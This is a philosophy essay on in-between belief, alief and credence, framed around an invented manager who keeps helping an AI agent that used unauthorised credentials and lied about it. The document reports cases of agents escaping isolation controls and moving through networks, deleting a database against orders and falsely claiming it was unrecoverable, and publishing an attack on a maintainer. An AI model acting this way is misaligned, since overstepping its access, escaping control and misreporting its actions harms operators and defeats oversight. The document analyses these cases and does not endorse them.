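# In-between belief, alief and people who half know that the AI system they help is misaligned

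## A person who helps a misaligned AI system and half knows it

People sometimes keep helping an AI system after it has given them reason to suspect that it is working toward ends nobody chose. A half-knowing helper aids a misaligned system and sincerely denies that it is misaligned, but in part acts as if it were, for example by taking small precautions that would be odd if nothing serious were wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about similar people, such as the husband who refuses to see his wife's affair or the courier who never looks inside the suitcase.

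In this invented example, Mara runs an AI agent for a logistics company. The agent carries out tasks by itself, with access to files and accounts. Logs show that it used credentials nobody had given it and then denied doing so, and an auditor has warned Mara about the agent. She sincerely says it was a glitch, but she keeps her own files off the system and avoids the auditor's calls. She tenses when the agent asks for wider access, but she grants it.

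Let P be the proposition "this system is misaligned", which is true in the example. The table lists eight things that Mara either does or would do if the occasion arose.

| | Mara | Fits believing P? |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | Tells colleagues, sincerely, that it was a glitch | No |
| What she concludes | Decides, on thinking it over, that the logs have an innocent explanation | No |
| What she feels | Tenses when the agent asks for wider access | Yes |
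| What she avoids | The auditor's calls | Yes |
| What she would bet | Would refuse an even-money bet that a full audit will clear the system | Yes |
| What she would tell a friend | Would advise a friend at another company to hold off installing it | Yes |
| What she would do for her own files | Keeps them off the system | Yes |
| What she does with the access request | Grants it | No |

Five rows fit believing P and three do not, but we can conclude very little from the count because most of the rows have a more ordinary explanation. Careful people keep private files off work systems out of habit, and some people find auditors tiresome. Avoiding the calls also seems to fit suspicion better than settled belief, since someone already convinced of P would have less to fear from hearing it again. Granting the access is weak evidence against belief, because a person who believed P and didn't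 mind would grant it too.

### Misalignment, and some terms for Mara's state of mind

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or operators did not intend and would reject. Developers train a modern AI system, largely by rewarding results that score well, rather than programming its aims directly, so the aims it learns can differ from the ones they had in mind. In a well-known example, which appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

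Nothing in the boat was broken, which is why the word "glitch" matters so much in Mara's case. A glitch is a fault that stops a system from doing what it otherwise would. A misaligned system may work very well toward the wrong aim, and wider access then lets it get further. Its "aim" here is what its behaviour reliably tends toward, which doesn't require malice or consciousness.

Most rows of the table describe dispositions, but granting the access is a single act, and Mara's conclusion about the logs is an occurrent judgment. A disposition is a standing tendency to act, feel or reason in a certain way under certain conditions. Mara is disposed to refuse the bet even if nobody ever offers it. An occurrent judgment is a conscious endorsement of a proposition at a particular moment, such as Mara's thought, as she closes the log file, that this was a glitch. That thought may last two seconds,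 and it can conflict with her tendency to tense up at access requests, which may last for months.

Credence is degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is traditionally measured with bets. Suppose Mara's credence in P is *c*, and she is offered a bet that wins her a dollar if the audit clears the system and loses her a dollar if it doesn't. If the audit is accurate, her expected gain in dollars is (1 − *c*) − *c*, or 1 − 2*c*, which is positive only when *c* is below 0.5. Her refusal therefore suggests a credence of at least 0.5, assuming she cares only about the money. But she probably cares about other things too. Many people would find it distasteful to bet on their own workplace, and if that is why she refused, we can't infer anything about *c* from her refusal.

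Rationalization is explaining away evidence because of what one wants to be true or wants to do. The motive distinguishes it from other explanations, so "It was a glitch" could be a sober diagnosis from one engineer and a rationalization from another. Self-deception is holding or avowing a welcome view against the evidence because one is motivated to. A person can rationalize a single log entry, but self-deception is more like a condition she ends up in. Philosophers disagree about what that condition consists of.

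### The dupe and the committed ally

If the logs had been clean and no auditor had ever called, Mara would be a dupe, someone who helps a misaligned system with no evidence that it is misaligned. She would be a committed ally, someone who affirms P and helps regardless, if she had the evidence, told a colleague that the agent was after something nobody asked for, and granted the access anyway, perhaps because she expected to profit or liked the agent's goal.

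The half-knowing helper falls between the dupe and the ally. She denies that the system is misaligned as sincerely as the dupe does, but she takes precautions that an ally might take. All three give the system the same access, so an onlooker who sees only that act can't tell them apart. Half-knowing helpers also vary widely. They include a busy manager who skimmed one warning and someone who would immediately say the system is misaligned if her own savings were at stake.

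### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

Several people are on record excusing an AI system, or continuing to work with it, after it misbehaved. None of these cases shows that a person knew a system was misaligned and helped it anyway. They are useful mainly because they show how little outsiders usually learn about the helper's state of mind.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the maintainers want a human who understands the change to be behind any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, with some invented details. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) recounts the incident and describes it as a real-world case of misaligned behaviour.

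The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes them at length in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator called the project a social experiment. They wrote that they had neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it before it went up, and that when the agent told them about comments on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By their own account, their whole response when the agent reported the angry reaction was to tell it "you should act more professional". According to The Decoder, the operator has apologised to Shambaugh. But the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator never explained why.

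Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too curious about how the experiment would play out to stop it. He may be right, but he was the target of the attack and is guessing about a stranger. He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he called the operator's hands-off story "very plausible". If the operator did direct or approve the attack, they wanted it published, and this is not a case of half-knowledge.

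Even if we accept the operator's account, it is unclear whether P holds. The file that set the agent's personality included instructions not to stand down and to call things out, and Shambaugh thinks the attack may have been a predictable, if unintended, result. The rebuke about professionalism would fit someone who saw bad manners and never asked what the agent was pursuing. The operator did run the agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, to protect their personal data, which resembles Mara's handling of her files. But people also isolate software they think well of, and the operator describes the isolation as part of the technical set-up. Nothing suggests that the attack prompted it.

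In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Professionals at OpenAI had already seen warning signs, which Sabin (2026) describes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, drawing on the company's technical report. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

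Neither Sabin nor OpenAI gives the on-call staff's reasons. The staff may have explained the signs away, or they may have thought in good faith that agents in a hacking test will do some hacking. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. OpenAI says that the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant, and that the company did not yet understand the wider implications. It had some incentive to say this, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it that same week. If this account is accurate, OpenAI's case differs from Mara's because the people who restarted the tests were not the people who had seen the board, whereas Mara makes the decision knowing about the warning herself.

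Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, openly kept using an AI agent after it failed badly. In July 2025 the agent, from the coding platform Replit, deleted a live database holding 1,206 executive records. Lemkin had told it to change nothing, and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin wrote that month that AI agents "cannot be trusted", in a post that appears in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), but he planned to keep using the app because he thought its advantages outweighed the risks for the time being.

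He also kept SaaStr's core content on an older, separate system. "I can't trust the AI Agent with it," he explained in SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* (vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI). From the outside, his precaution looks the same as Mara guarding her files, but the reason Lemkin gives matches what he does, whereas Mara's precautions conflict with everything she says about the system.

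By late 2025 he had become much warmer toward the agent. In SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* (2025), he attributed the first failure to too complex an app and too immature an agent. This could be rationalization, but that would be hard to prove, because Replit had since separated development databases from live ones and released a new version of the agent, which gave him some reason to view it more kindly. It is also doubtful that the deletion was misalignment. Replit blamed the false claim about recovery on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident falsehoods.

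Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot users who take up projects started by a chatbot persona, such as spreading short prompts that bring out more of the same behaviour. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a summary of that work, reports such projects in about 30% of cases. It also quotes the closest thing to a half-admission, a Reddit user's joke that "We are being used as copy and paste bots", with a laughing emoji. People can joke about a thought without committing to it, so one line isn't enough to tell whether this user believed it.

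### Belief, knowledge and blame

Arguments about people like these tend to focus on the question "did she know?", which speakers use to ask about belief, knowledge and blame at once.

What Mara believes is a matter of her own psychology, and would be the same if P were false and the agent had been harmless all along. Whether she knows P also depends on whether P is true and her grounds for it are good enough. A manager who distrusts every machine on principle might correctly believe P of Mara's agent without knowing P. Most philosophers hold that knowing something includes believing it, though some deny this, and the disagreement matters in cases like Mara's.

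Whether a person is to blame doesn't depend only on whether she believed or knew P. A dupe whose job was to read the logs, but who never opened them, may deserve blame although she neither believed nor knew P. An ally who grants access because someone has threatened her children may know P and still have an excuse. So Mara may be to blame even if she did not fully believe P. If she did know P, we would still need to ask how much pressure she was under and what else she could have done.

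There are five main rival descriptions of Mara. She may believe P only in part. She may believe the system is sound while an alief inclines her to feel and act as if it were not. (Alief is the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term for an automatic state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act.) She may believe P and hide it from herself. She may be pretending, or she may have made an honest mistake. Choosing among these descriptions depends on how good her evidence was, whether a person can know what she does not fully believe, and what blame requires.

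## The view that the helper only partly believes the system is misaligned

Colleagues who heard Mara in the meeting would say she doesn't believe the agent is misaligned, but anyone who has noticed where she keeps her own files might say she does. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) argued that it is sometimes not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that they fail to believe it, even when we know everything relevant about them. He calls such cases in-between belief. His argument depends on a particular view of what belief is, and most of his critics attack that view.

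### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

The view goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who asked in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) what it takes to believe that some ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this readily tells herself and others that the ice is thin, agrees with people who say so, objects when people deny it, and draws conclusions from the fact that it is thin. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Ryle thought that believing the ice is thin consists in being prone to do and feel many different things like these.

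Schwitzgebel based a theory of belief on this list. A stereotype, in his sense, is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The one for a hot temper, for example, includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel holds that to believe P is nothing more than to match the dispositional stereotype for believing P, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

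The dispositions can be behavioural, felt (he calls these "phenomenal") or cognitive. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will go to the fridge when he wants one, feel surprised if he finds none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Even the tendency to think "P" with a feeling of assent isn't enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand, or assent while deceiving themselves. The theory also differs from behaviourism because it counts feelings, so Mara's tension would count even if nobody ever saw it.

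We can know roughly what a belief's stereotype includes without writing it down. Schwitzgebel points out that we could say roughly how someone would act if they believed Ed's bowling ball was stuffed with custard, though nobody has ever believed this. Few people have met anyone who thinks the AI agent in their own office is misaligned, but most could guess that such a person would restrict its access, warn colleagues, feel uneasy when it requested more access, and not be surprised if an audit of it went badly.

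### Excuses and their limits

These dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may keep quiet about his beer when a thirsty guest arrives because he is stingy, or because a gunman has ordered him to say nothing. Either reason excuses his silence, and Schwitzgebel says that an excused deviation doesn't count at all against ascribing the belief. If Mara's manager had threatened to sack her unless she granted the access, we couldn't infer from her granting it whether she believed P.

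Excuses need limits, since otherwise we could ascribe any belief to anyone and explain away whatever didn't fit. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state an exact rule, but he suggests considering how widely the rest of the pattern is likely to fail, given this failure, and how much the exceptions matter to whoever is using the description. Once the guest leaves, Joe goes back to acting as if there is beer in his fridge. We can test Mara's excuse the same way by supposing that her company stopped judging her by delivery times, which the agent improves. If she would then cut its access at once, she was probably yielding to pressure, but that excuse fails if she would go on approving its requests as before.

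Excuses can also support Mara's innocence. Keeping her files off the system deviates from the stereotype for believing that the system is sound, but a lifelong habit of keeping private files off work machines would excuse the deviation. So we have to check her against both stereotypes.

### Why "believes" is a vague word

If excuses don't cover every case, some people must have part of the stereotype and no excuse for lacking the rest. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel argues that people vary along many dimensions, from matching the stereotype completely to not matching it at all, with no sharp line in between. "Believes that P" is then a vague predicate, like "tall". He compares asking whether such a person believes that P to asking whether his computer is stable when it tends to crash after a print job. He could reasonably say yes to his son, who wants to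 play games on a plane, and no to a friend who wants to print her dissertation. A careful general answer would describe when the computer crashes instead of calling it stable or unstable.

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the Black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a Black student says something insightful than when a white or Asian student does, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black job applicant is clever. She may know this about herself and try to change. We can say that she believes in equality if we want to predict which side she will take in a debate, but Schwitzgebel thinks a Black student advising another about taking her class could fairly say that she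 doesn't.

Geraldine, from the 2002 paper, is closer to Mara than Juliet is, because Juliet may not be deceiving herself. Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it, and over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. But she is afraid and suspicious when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and when he denies smoking, she can tell he is lying. In some moods she would admit to her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would sincerely take it back. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, adds a self-deceived lover who sincerely says their partner is faithful but at times behaves like someone who has found out about an affair.

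Once we have described all of Geraldine's dispositions, Schwitzgebel writes, "There are no further facts to report." So he thinks there is no hidden fact about whether she really believes one thing or the other.

### Mara's table again

On this account, Mara is a good candidate for in-between belief in P, but the table leaves out some of the dispositions that matter most. Schwitzgebel grants that a man trembling on a glass floor high in the air still believes the floor will hold him, because his deviation is narrow and arguably has an excuse. Juliet's deviation is broad and includes the conclusions she reaches about particular people. So we would want to know what Mara infers in an ordinary week, such as whether she wonders if the agent was involved when a shipment goes missing, or double-checks its reports because it once lied to her. She is well in between if she often does such things,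 but much closer to someone who simply believes it was a glitch if she only tenses up and keeps her files elsewhere.

Mara also differs from Juliet in that her actions conflict with one another as well as with her words. Her most consequential action, granting the access, fits her denial. Judging her by her actions rather than her words is therefore a poor way to find out what she believes.

A simple answer is still enough for a limited purpose. A press officer who wants to know what Mara will tell a journalist can use "she doesn't think it's misaligned". Her friend at the other company, who is deciding whether to install the same agent, would learn more from "she thinks something is wrong with it". To predict what will happen to the next access request, the security team should assume that she will treat the system as sound. An auditor recording what Mara believed has no such limited purpose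 and should describe the whole pattern.

### The verdicts that Schwitzgebel rejects

Other philosophers have given more definite answers about people like Juliet, and Schwitzgebel argues against four of them.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people believe what they affirm on reflection. On their view, Mara believes that the system is sound, and her tension and precautions come from something other than belief, which Gendler calls alief. They reason that belief responds to evidence, whereas habits and automatic reactions mostly don't. Schwitzgebel thinks they exaggerate the difference. When he starts parking in a new lot, his automatic route after work changes too, sometimes at once. Considered judgments, on the other hand, often resist evidence. He suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up their view of race and intelligence if they were shown good evidence against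 it. Mara's case supports him if her tension began after she read the logs, because her automatic reactions would then have responded to the evidence better than her considered opinion did.

David Hunter holds that people can have beliefs they themselves judge to be false, so Mara might believe P while judging it false. If Schwitzgebel had to choose, he would say that Juliet has the racist belief, since it fits more of her daily behaviour. But he objects that this answer leaves out how she reasons when she thinks carefully and which side she would take in an argument. He adds that someone who judges a belief false already lacks part of it. If Mara sincerely rejects P, she doesn't treat it as true in at least one important respect.

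Mara might believe P at night and disbelieve it at work, but Schwitzgebel's objection to such accounts is that people keep their beliefs while they are thinking about something else. Juliet has some attitude to racial equality even while she mows the lawn, and a theory that covers only the moments when the subject comes up doesn't describe that attitude. Juliet can also be in conflict at a single moment, as when she undervalues a Black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Mara may be in the same position when she tenses at a request and sincerely thinks it is fine.

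Finally, she might believe both P and its negation. Schwitzgebel replies that saying this confuses people until someone explains in which respects she acts like a believer in P and in which she doesn't, and adds nothing afterward. This is the weakest of his four replies because it relies on his own theory, on which nobody can fully match two opposite stereotypes at once. He admits that the point risks begging the question. Philosophers who treat beliefs as items stored in the mind think a person can store two that conflict, and they say that attributing both gives us information about how the mind is built.

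### Why conduct should count

Someone could accept all these descriptions and still reserve the word "belief" for what people sincerely endorse. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, calls this position intellectualism. He favours pragmatism, the view that fully believing something also requires living accordingly. He doesn't claim that the facts settle the matter, but he thinks that when we can reasonably classify a case in more than one way, we should choose the way that serves us best.

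He argues that "belief" is among the most important words in philosophy and should therefore go to the most important thing it could plausibly name. He thinks that is a person's general way of acting and reacting, and he suggests "judgment" for the intellectual part. He gives three reasons. Using the word this way expresses a better set of values, because changing one's life is harder than talking. It keeps philosophers interested in the whole of how people live. And it discourages what he calls "noxiously comfortable self-opinions". Mara's case illustrates the last reason. If belief is endorsement, she can find out what she believes by asking herself about the logs, and she will answer "glitch" and stop there. If conduct counts, she also has to explain why her files are somewhere else.

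Schwitzgebel acknowledges that this view has a drawback. We ascribe beliefs partly to report what people would say and partly to predict what they will do, and the two usually agree. When a colleague asks Mara whether she believes it was a glitch, he wants to hear what she thinks, and "kind of" would be misleading. Mara might also become defensive if someone told her she didn't fully believe what she was saying. Schwitzgebel treats it as an open empirical question whether blunt or gentle confrontation works better.

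Most of Schwitzgebel's examples involve beliefs that people are proud of, about equality or the importance of family, while Mara's is about a piece of software. But one of his minor characters, Nancy, is very like Mara. Nancy sincerely says that her underachieving adult son will soon be one of his company's top salespeople, though much of her behavior is more realistic. Schwitzgebel thinks she is right to be cautious, and that it would be good if people like her acted more readily against their stated opinions once they saw their beliefs as mixed. Mara might find it easier to refuse the next request if she stopped thinking of her unease as a lapse.

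This argument is about how to use the word "belief", and we can't learn anything new about Mara's mind from it. Schwitzgebel has no objection in principle to philosophers who keep the intellectualist usage and also urge people to watch their conduct. He only guesses that his own usage would do more good, and nobody has tested that.

### Credence that changes with the setting

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies to the 2001 paper in which Schwitzgebel first set out the idea of in-between belief. He offers a simpler description, suggesting that in-between belief in P may just be a credence in P that is highly sensitive to context.

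Suppose Mara's credence in P is 0.1 in a meeting and 0.6 when she is alone at night. Her expected gain from the one-dollar bet on the audit, 1 − 2*c*, is then 80 cents in the meeting, so she should take the bet. At night she should expect to lose 20 cents, so she should refuse it. This change in credence explains why she sounds so sure at work and behaves so differently at home. A single credence between the two would explain her behavior less well. At 0.35, the average, she would take the bet at any hour and sound doubtful in meetings, but she does neither.

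Rowbottom points out that credences depend on background information, so someone can consistently have a credence of 0 in a proposition given one body of information and 1 given another. But this doesn't explain why Mara's credence changes, because she has the same logs and the same warning at both times. Moving from a credence of 0.1 to 0.6 raises her odds from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. To make that change rationally, she would have to learn something on the way home that was 13.5 times as likely if P were true as if it were false, and she learns nothing. Rowbottom could accept this, since he allows that credences may change for bad reasons, such as mood. He is defending degrees of belief as a way of describing people, and he doesn't claim that they are rational.

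Schwitzgebel would ask what Mara's credence is while she is driving and not thinking about the agent. Rowbottom's best answer is probably to give a different number for each setting. But a list of how she would bet in each setting describes her dispositions, so that answer makes the two views much closer than they first appear.

They differ over conflict within a single setting. Mara's tension while she approves a request doesn't prove much because, as Rowbottom argues, strength of feeling is a poor guide to credence. He quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". A more revealing test would be to offer her the bet in the meeting, straight after she has said it was a glitch. If she refuses, and isn't simply embarrassed to gamble at work, her credence by the betting measure is at least 0.5 while she is confidently denying P. Schwitzgebel made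 a similar point about Geraldine. She is quite confident one way about Adam in some situations and quite confident the other way in others, rather than mildly unsure, as one might be about an election.

A steady low credence would also explain more of the table than one might expect. Say that Mara's credence in P is always 0.1. Keeping her files elsewhere takes her an hour, and losing them would set her back forty. Leaving them on the system has an expected loss of four hours, so the precaution is worth the hour. Suppose also that granting the access saves her ten hours if the system is sound and loses her fifty if it isn't. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or four hours, so she grants it, and her two choices are consistent. (If the possible loss were a hundred hours she should refuse, and the loss to her company could easily be larger than the loss to her.) Advising a friend to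 wait also takes little effort, and makes sense at 0.1.

Some philosophers would go further and say that Mara may fully believe the system is sound. *Acting Upon Uncertain Beliefs* describes Ross and Schroeder's proposal that believing something partly consists in tending to treat it as true in one's reasoning whenever it bears on a decision. On their view, a particular context can override this tendency, and the risk to her files might do so. Her refusal of an even-money bet is much harder to explain this way, since at 0.1 she should be glad to take it. The refusal is therefore better evidence of in-between belief than the files are, although an onlooker would notice the files more readily.

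Rowbottom has two further complaints about stereotypes. He imagines a skater who is sure that the ice is thin, and who shudders and skates warily, but warns nobody because he would love to see someone fall in. The skater's behaviour is mixed even though his belief is definite. Schwitzgebel agrees, and counts the skater's malice as an excuse. Rowbottom also asks how anyone could measure what proportion of a stereotype a person matches if the list of dispositions never ends. Schwitzgebel offered the proportion only as a rough guide, alongside how central each disposition is, but the complaint does rule out reading the score in Mara's table as a measure of how far she believes P. Adding ten more small precautions to the table would raise that score from five out of eight to fifteen out of eighteen without any change in Mara.

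### Whether dispositions explain anything

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that dispositions describe behaviour without explaining it. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile, since something also has to hit it. They argue that, similarly, a disposition causes behaviour only when some mental event also occurs, such as the activation of a mental representation. They defend representationalism, the view that believing something means having a mental representation with that content stored and available for reasoning.

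Schwitzgebel argued that representations explain in-between cases poorly, because a representation seems to be either in the mind or not. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another, and that different mental processes draw on different fragments. On this view, Mara has "this system is misaligned" in one fragment and "this system is sound" in another, and she believes both all the time, even when she is thinking about neither. She uses the second when she speaks and plans, and the first when she decides where to put her files.

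They support this with research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a very dull task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. The people who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. On the usual explanation, $1, unlike $20, was not a good enough reason to lie, so the poorly paid group felt bad about lying and relieved the feeling by deciding that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain Geraldine's lunch in a similar way. Hearing about someone else's child activates both of her beliefs about Adam, and she relieves the discomfort of the conflict by being hard on her friend. Schwitzgebel included this detail in his story, but his theory doesn't predict it.

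If they are right, we should expect some things of Mara that a bare list of her dispositions doesn't suggest. She should be unusually severe about another company whose agent gets out of hand. If she granted the access for a trivial reason, she should think better of the agent afterwards than she would have if her manager had forced her to grant it. And if the problem is that her suspicion doesn't affect her decision, printing the auditor's warning on the approval screen might change what she does.

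Schwitzgebel replies that a deeper explanation is welcome when there is evidence for it, but that there is little evidence that believing P typically involves a stored representation of P. Nobody supposes that extraverts have an internal switch set to "E" just because we want a cause for their behaviour. He doesn't rule out stored representations, but he won't define belief in terms of them. In a 2016 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, he writes that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the exact structure that a person has when she believes her daughter is at school.

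Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum seem to have the stronger argument about causes, but their view is less useful for telling half-knowing helpers from other people. They think people acquire beliefs automatically, perhaps even when they consciously reject what they hear. If so, Mara may have believed P as soon as the auditor said it, and so may a colleague who overheard and laughed it off. To tell them apart, we would still need to know how much the belief affects what each of them does, which is a question about their dispositions.

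The two sides are still arguing. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, drafted for *The Nature of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2023) lists three problems for representationalists. First, they have to say which representation causes a given action. In Mara's case it could be "the agent is misaligned", "the agent takes credentials" or "the agent might read my files", and it is hard to see what would decide between them. Second, they have to say which of countless near-duplicates a person has actually stored. Third, they have to allow for beliefs that change gradually. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed a test for the second problem. They predict that, other things being equal, people will affirm something they have stored faster than something they must work out. For example, someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets should take longer to affirm that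 there are fewer than 127.

Oxford University Press published the volume in April 2026. Another chapter in it, *Lack of Attitude* (2026), criticises both camps and proposes an account based on models, but keeps talk of beliefs as an idealisation we can't do without. Representationalists have not given up their view either, and everyone still starts from the same everyday idea of belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) begin their encyclopedia entry, *Belief*, by defining belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. It is hard to say whether Mara regards it as true that the system is misaligned.

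### Beliefs as information

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, doubt that most beliefs have a stereotype. How people act on a belief depends on what else is in their minds. Socrates drank from the cup even though he believed it held hemlock. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether she has a train to catch. Greedy or short-tempered people tend to behave in characteristic ways, but a belief on its own doesn't incline anyone to do anything in particular. They see beliefs as stored information, which people use in different ways according to what they want.

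This objection is a problem for Mara's table, because the column headed "Fits believing P?" assumes that she wants to protect her files, her friend and her company. A committed ally who believes P would gladly grant the access. A safety researcher who believes P might ask to spend more time with the agent, and would eagerly take the auditor's calls. None of these responses is an odd exception, and there may be no normal way of behaving for people who think that an AI system is misaligned.

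Schwitzgebel can partly answer this by including Mara's desires in the description: if she wants her files to be safe, she will tend to keep them off the system. He can do this because he isn't trying to define belief without mentioning other mental states. Moore and Botterill reply that for most beliefs such a list would be hopelessly long, because it would have to cover every desire and every situation. Schwitzgebel's stronger answer is that the stereotype for a belief also includes ways of thinking and feeling. The ally, the researcher and a frightened manager want different things, but if they believe P, they should all expect the agent to take more credentials when it can, and none of them should be surprised when an audit goes badly. Moore and Botterill would say that these expectations are effects of the belief, and Schwitzgebel would say that they are part of it. On either view, someone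 investigating Mara should ask what she expects the agent to do next, because her answer is better evidence of what she believes than where she keeps her files.

The dispute also makes only a limited difference to the verdict on Mara. Moore and Botterill sort in-between cases by cause. Some people have trouble reaching a stored belief, as with a half-forgotten name. Others hold two conflicting beliefs, and others have a conscious belief that conflicts with an unconscious process. Mara's advice to her friend is too deliberate to be a reflex, so she seems most like someone with conflicting beliefs. But Moore and Botterill also say that a representation may influence only some of what a person does, and that no general rule determines how much influence it needs before she "really" believes it. They accept a vague answer in some cases, so they can be as reluctant as Schwitzgebel to give a plain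 yes or no on whether Mara believes the system is misaligned.

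## The view that the helper believes one thing and alieves another

Mara tenses when the agent asks for wider access, but people can react to a danger without believing in it. They grip the armrest during horror films and shudder at heights they know to be safe. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argued that such reactions come from a distinct mental state she called alief. If Mara's unease is an alief, she may fully believe that the system is sound, and we don't have to say that she half believes anything. This explains her tension well but most of her other behavior poorly.

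### The glass walkway

In March 2007 the Skywalk, a glass walkway, opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors can see the drop through the glass beneath them. A newspaper reporter watched one woman clutch the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move toward the middle. Gendler thinks visitors who do walk to the middle must believe the glass will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto a platform that high. But they also alieve something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

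Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state whose representational, affective and behavioural contents are linked by association. Something in the person's surroundings or own mind activates it, whether or not they notice, and it can be occurrent or dispositional.

On the Skywalk, the representational part is the sight of a sheer drop, the affective part is fear, and the behavioural part is a readiness to step back. This readiness makes stepping back more likely, but a determined visitor can still walk on. The parts are linked by association, which means that they tend to become active together because of what has happened to the visitor or her ancestors, not because she works out from the sight of the drop that she ought to be afraid.

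Thinking about something can activate an alief, just as seeing it can. Gendler uses rubber vomit as an example, and she suspects that her readers feel mild disgust as they read about it. Someone who would panic on the Skywalk has the alief dispositionally while she sits at home, and it becomes occurrent when she steps onto the glass. The definition covers only typical aliefs because Gendler allows that some may lack an obvious feeling or a clear urge to move.

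Alief is so named because Gendler takes it to be associative, automatic and arational (neither rational nor irrational). Strictly speaking, a visitor alieves the drop, the fear and the retreat together, though Gendler admits that it is natural to say more loosely that the visitor alieves that the floor is dangerous. The looser wording is convenient for describing Mara too, but it makes an alief sound like an opinion, and Gendler's critics dispute whether aliefs resemble opinions.

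### Rozin's bottles

Gendler's most useful evidence came from the psychologist Paul Rozin. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) showed that Americans often act in line with two magical "laws" that anthropologists had described in traditional cultures. These are contagion, the idea that things pass on their properties by touch, and similarity, the idea that things that look alike share properties. People didn't want to drink juice after someone had stirred it with a sterilized dead cockroach, or to eat good chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces.

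In one experiment, people watched sugar go into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were still reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label, even though, according to the researchers, they knew this was foolish.

Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990), in *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, then changed the label. The experimenter opened a container of Domino sugar in front of each participant and filled two brown bottles about a quarter full. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones, also preceded by the word "not". The participant again chose which label went on which bottle. Using a new spoon for each bottle, the experimenter mixed half a spoonful into a separate cup of unsweetened red Kool-Aid,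 and the participant chose between the cups.

People were still reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not poison" bottle, though less so than in the earlier experiment. Gendler calls their reluctance considerable, whereas Rozin, Markwith and Ross report only "some reluctance" in their abstract. A small effect is enough for her argument. The participants had seen the sugar go in and the bottle was labelled "not poison", so any reluctance is hard to explain by what they believed.

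### Why alief is neither belief nor imagination

It is easy to tell what the people in Gendler's examples believe. They readily say that the walkway is safe or that the bottle contains sugar. They would bet on it and draw conclusions from it, and their behaviour as a whole fits it. The reaction that doesn't fit persists even when they think hard about the facts. Rozin's participants could be thinking clearly "this is sugar" and still hesitate.

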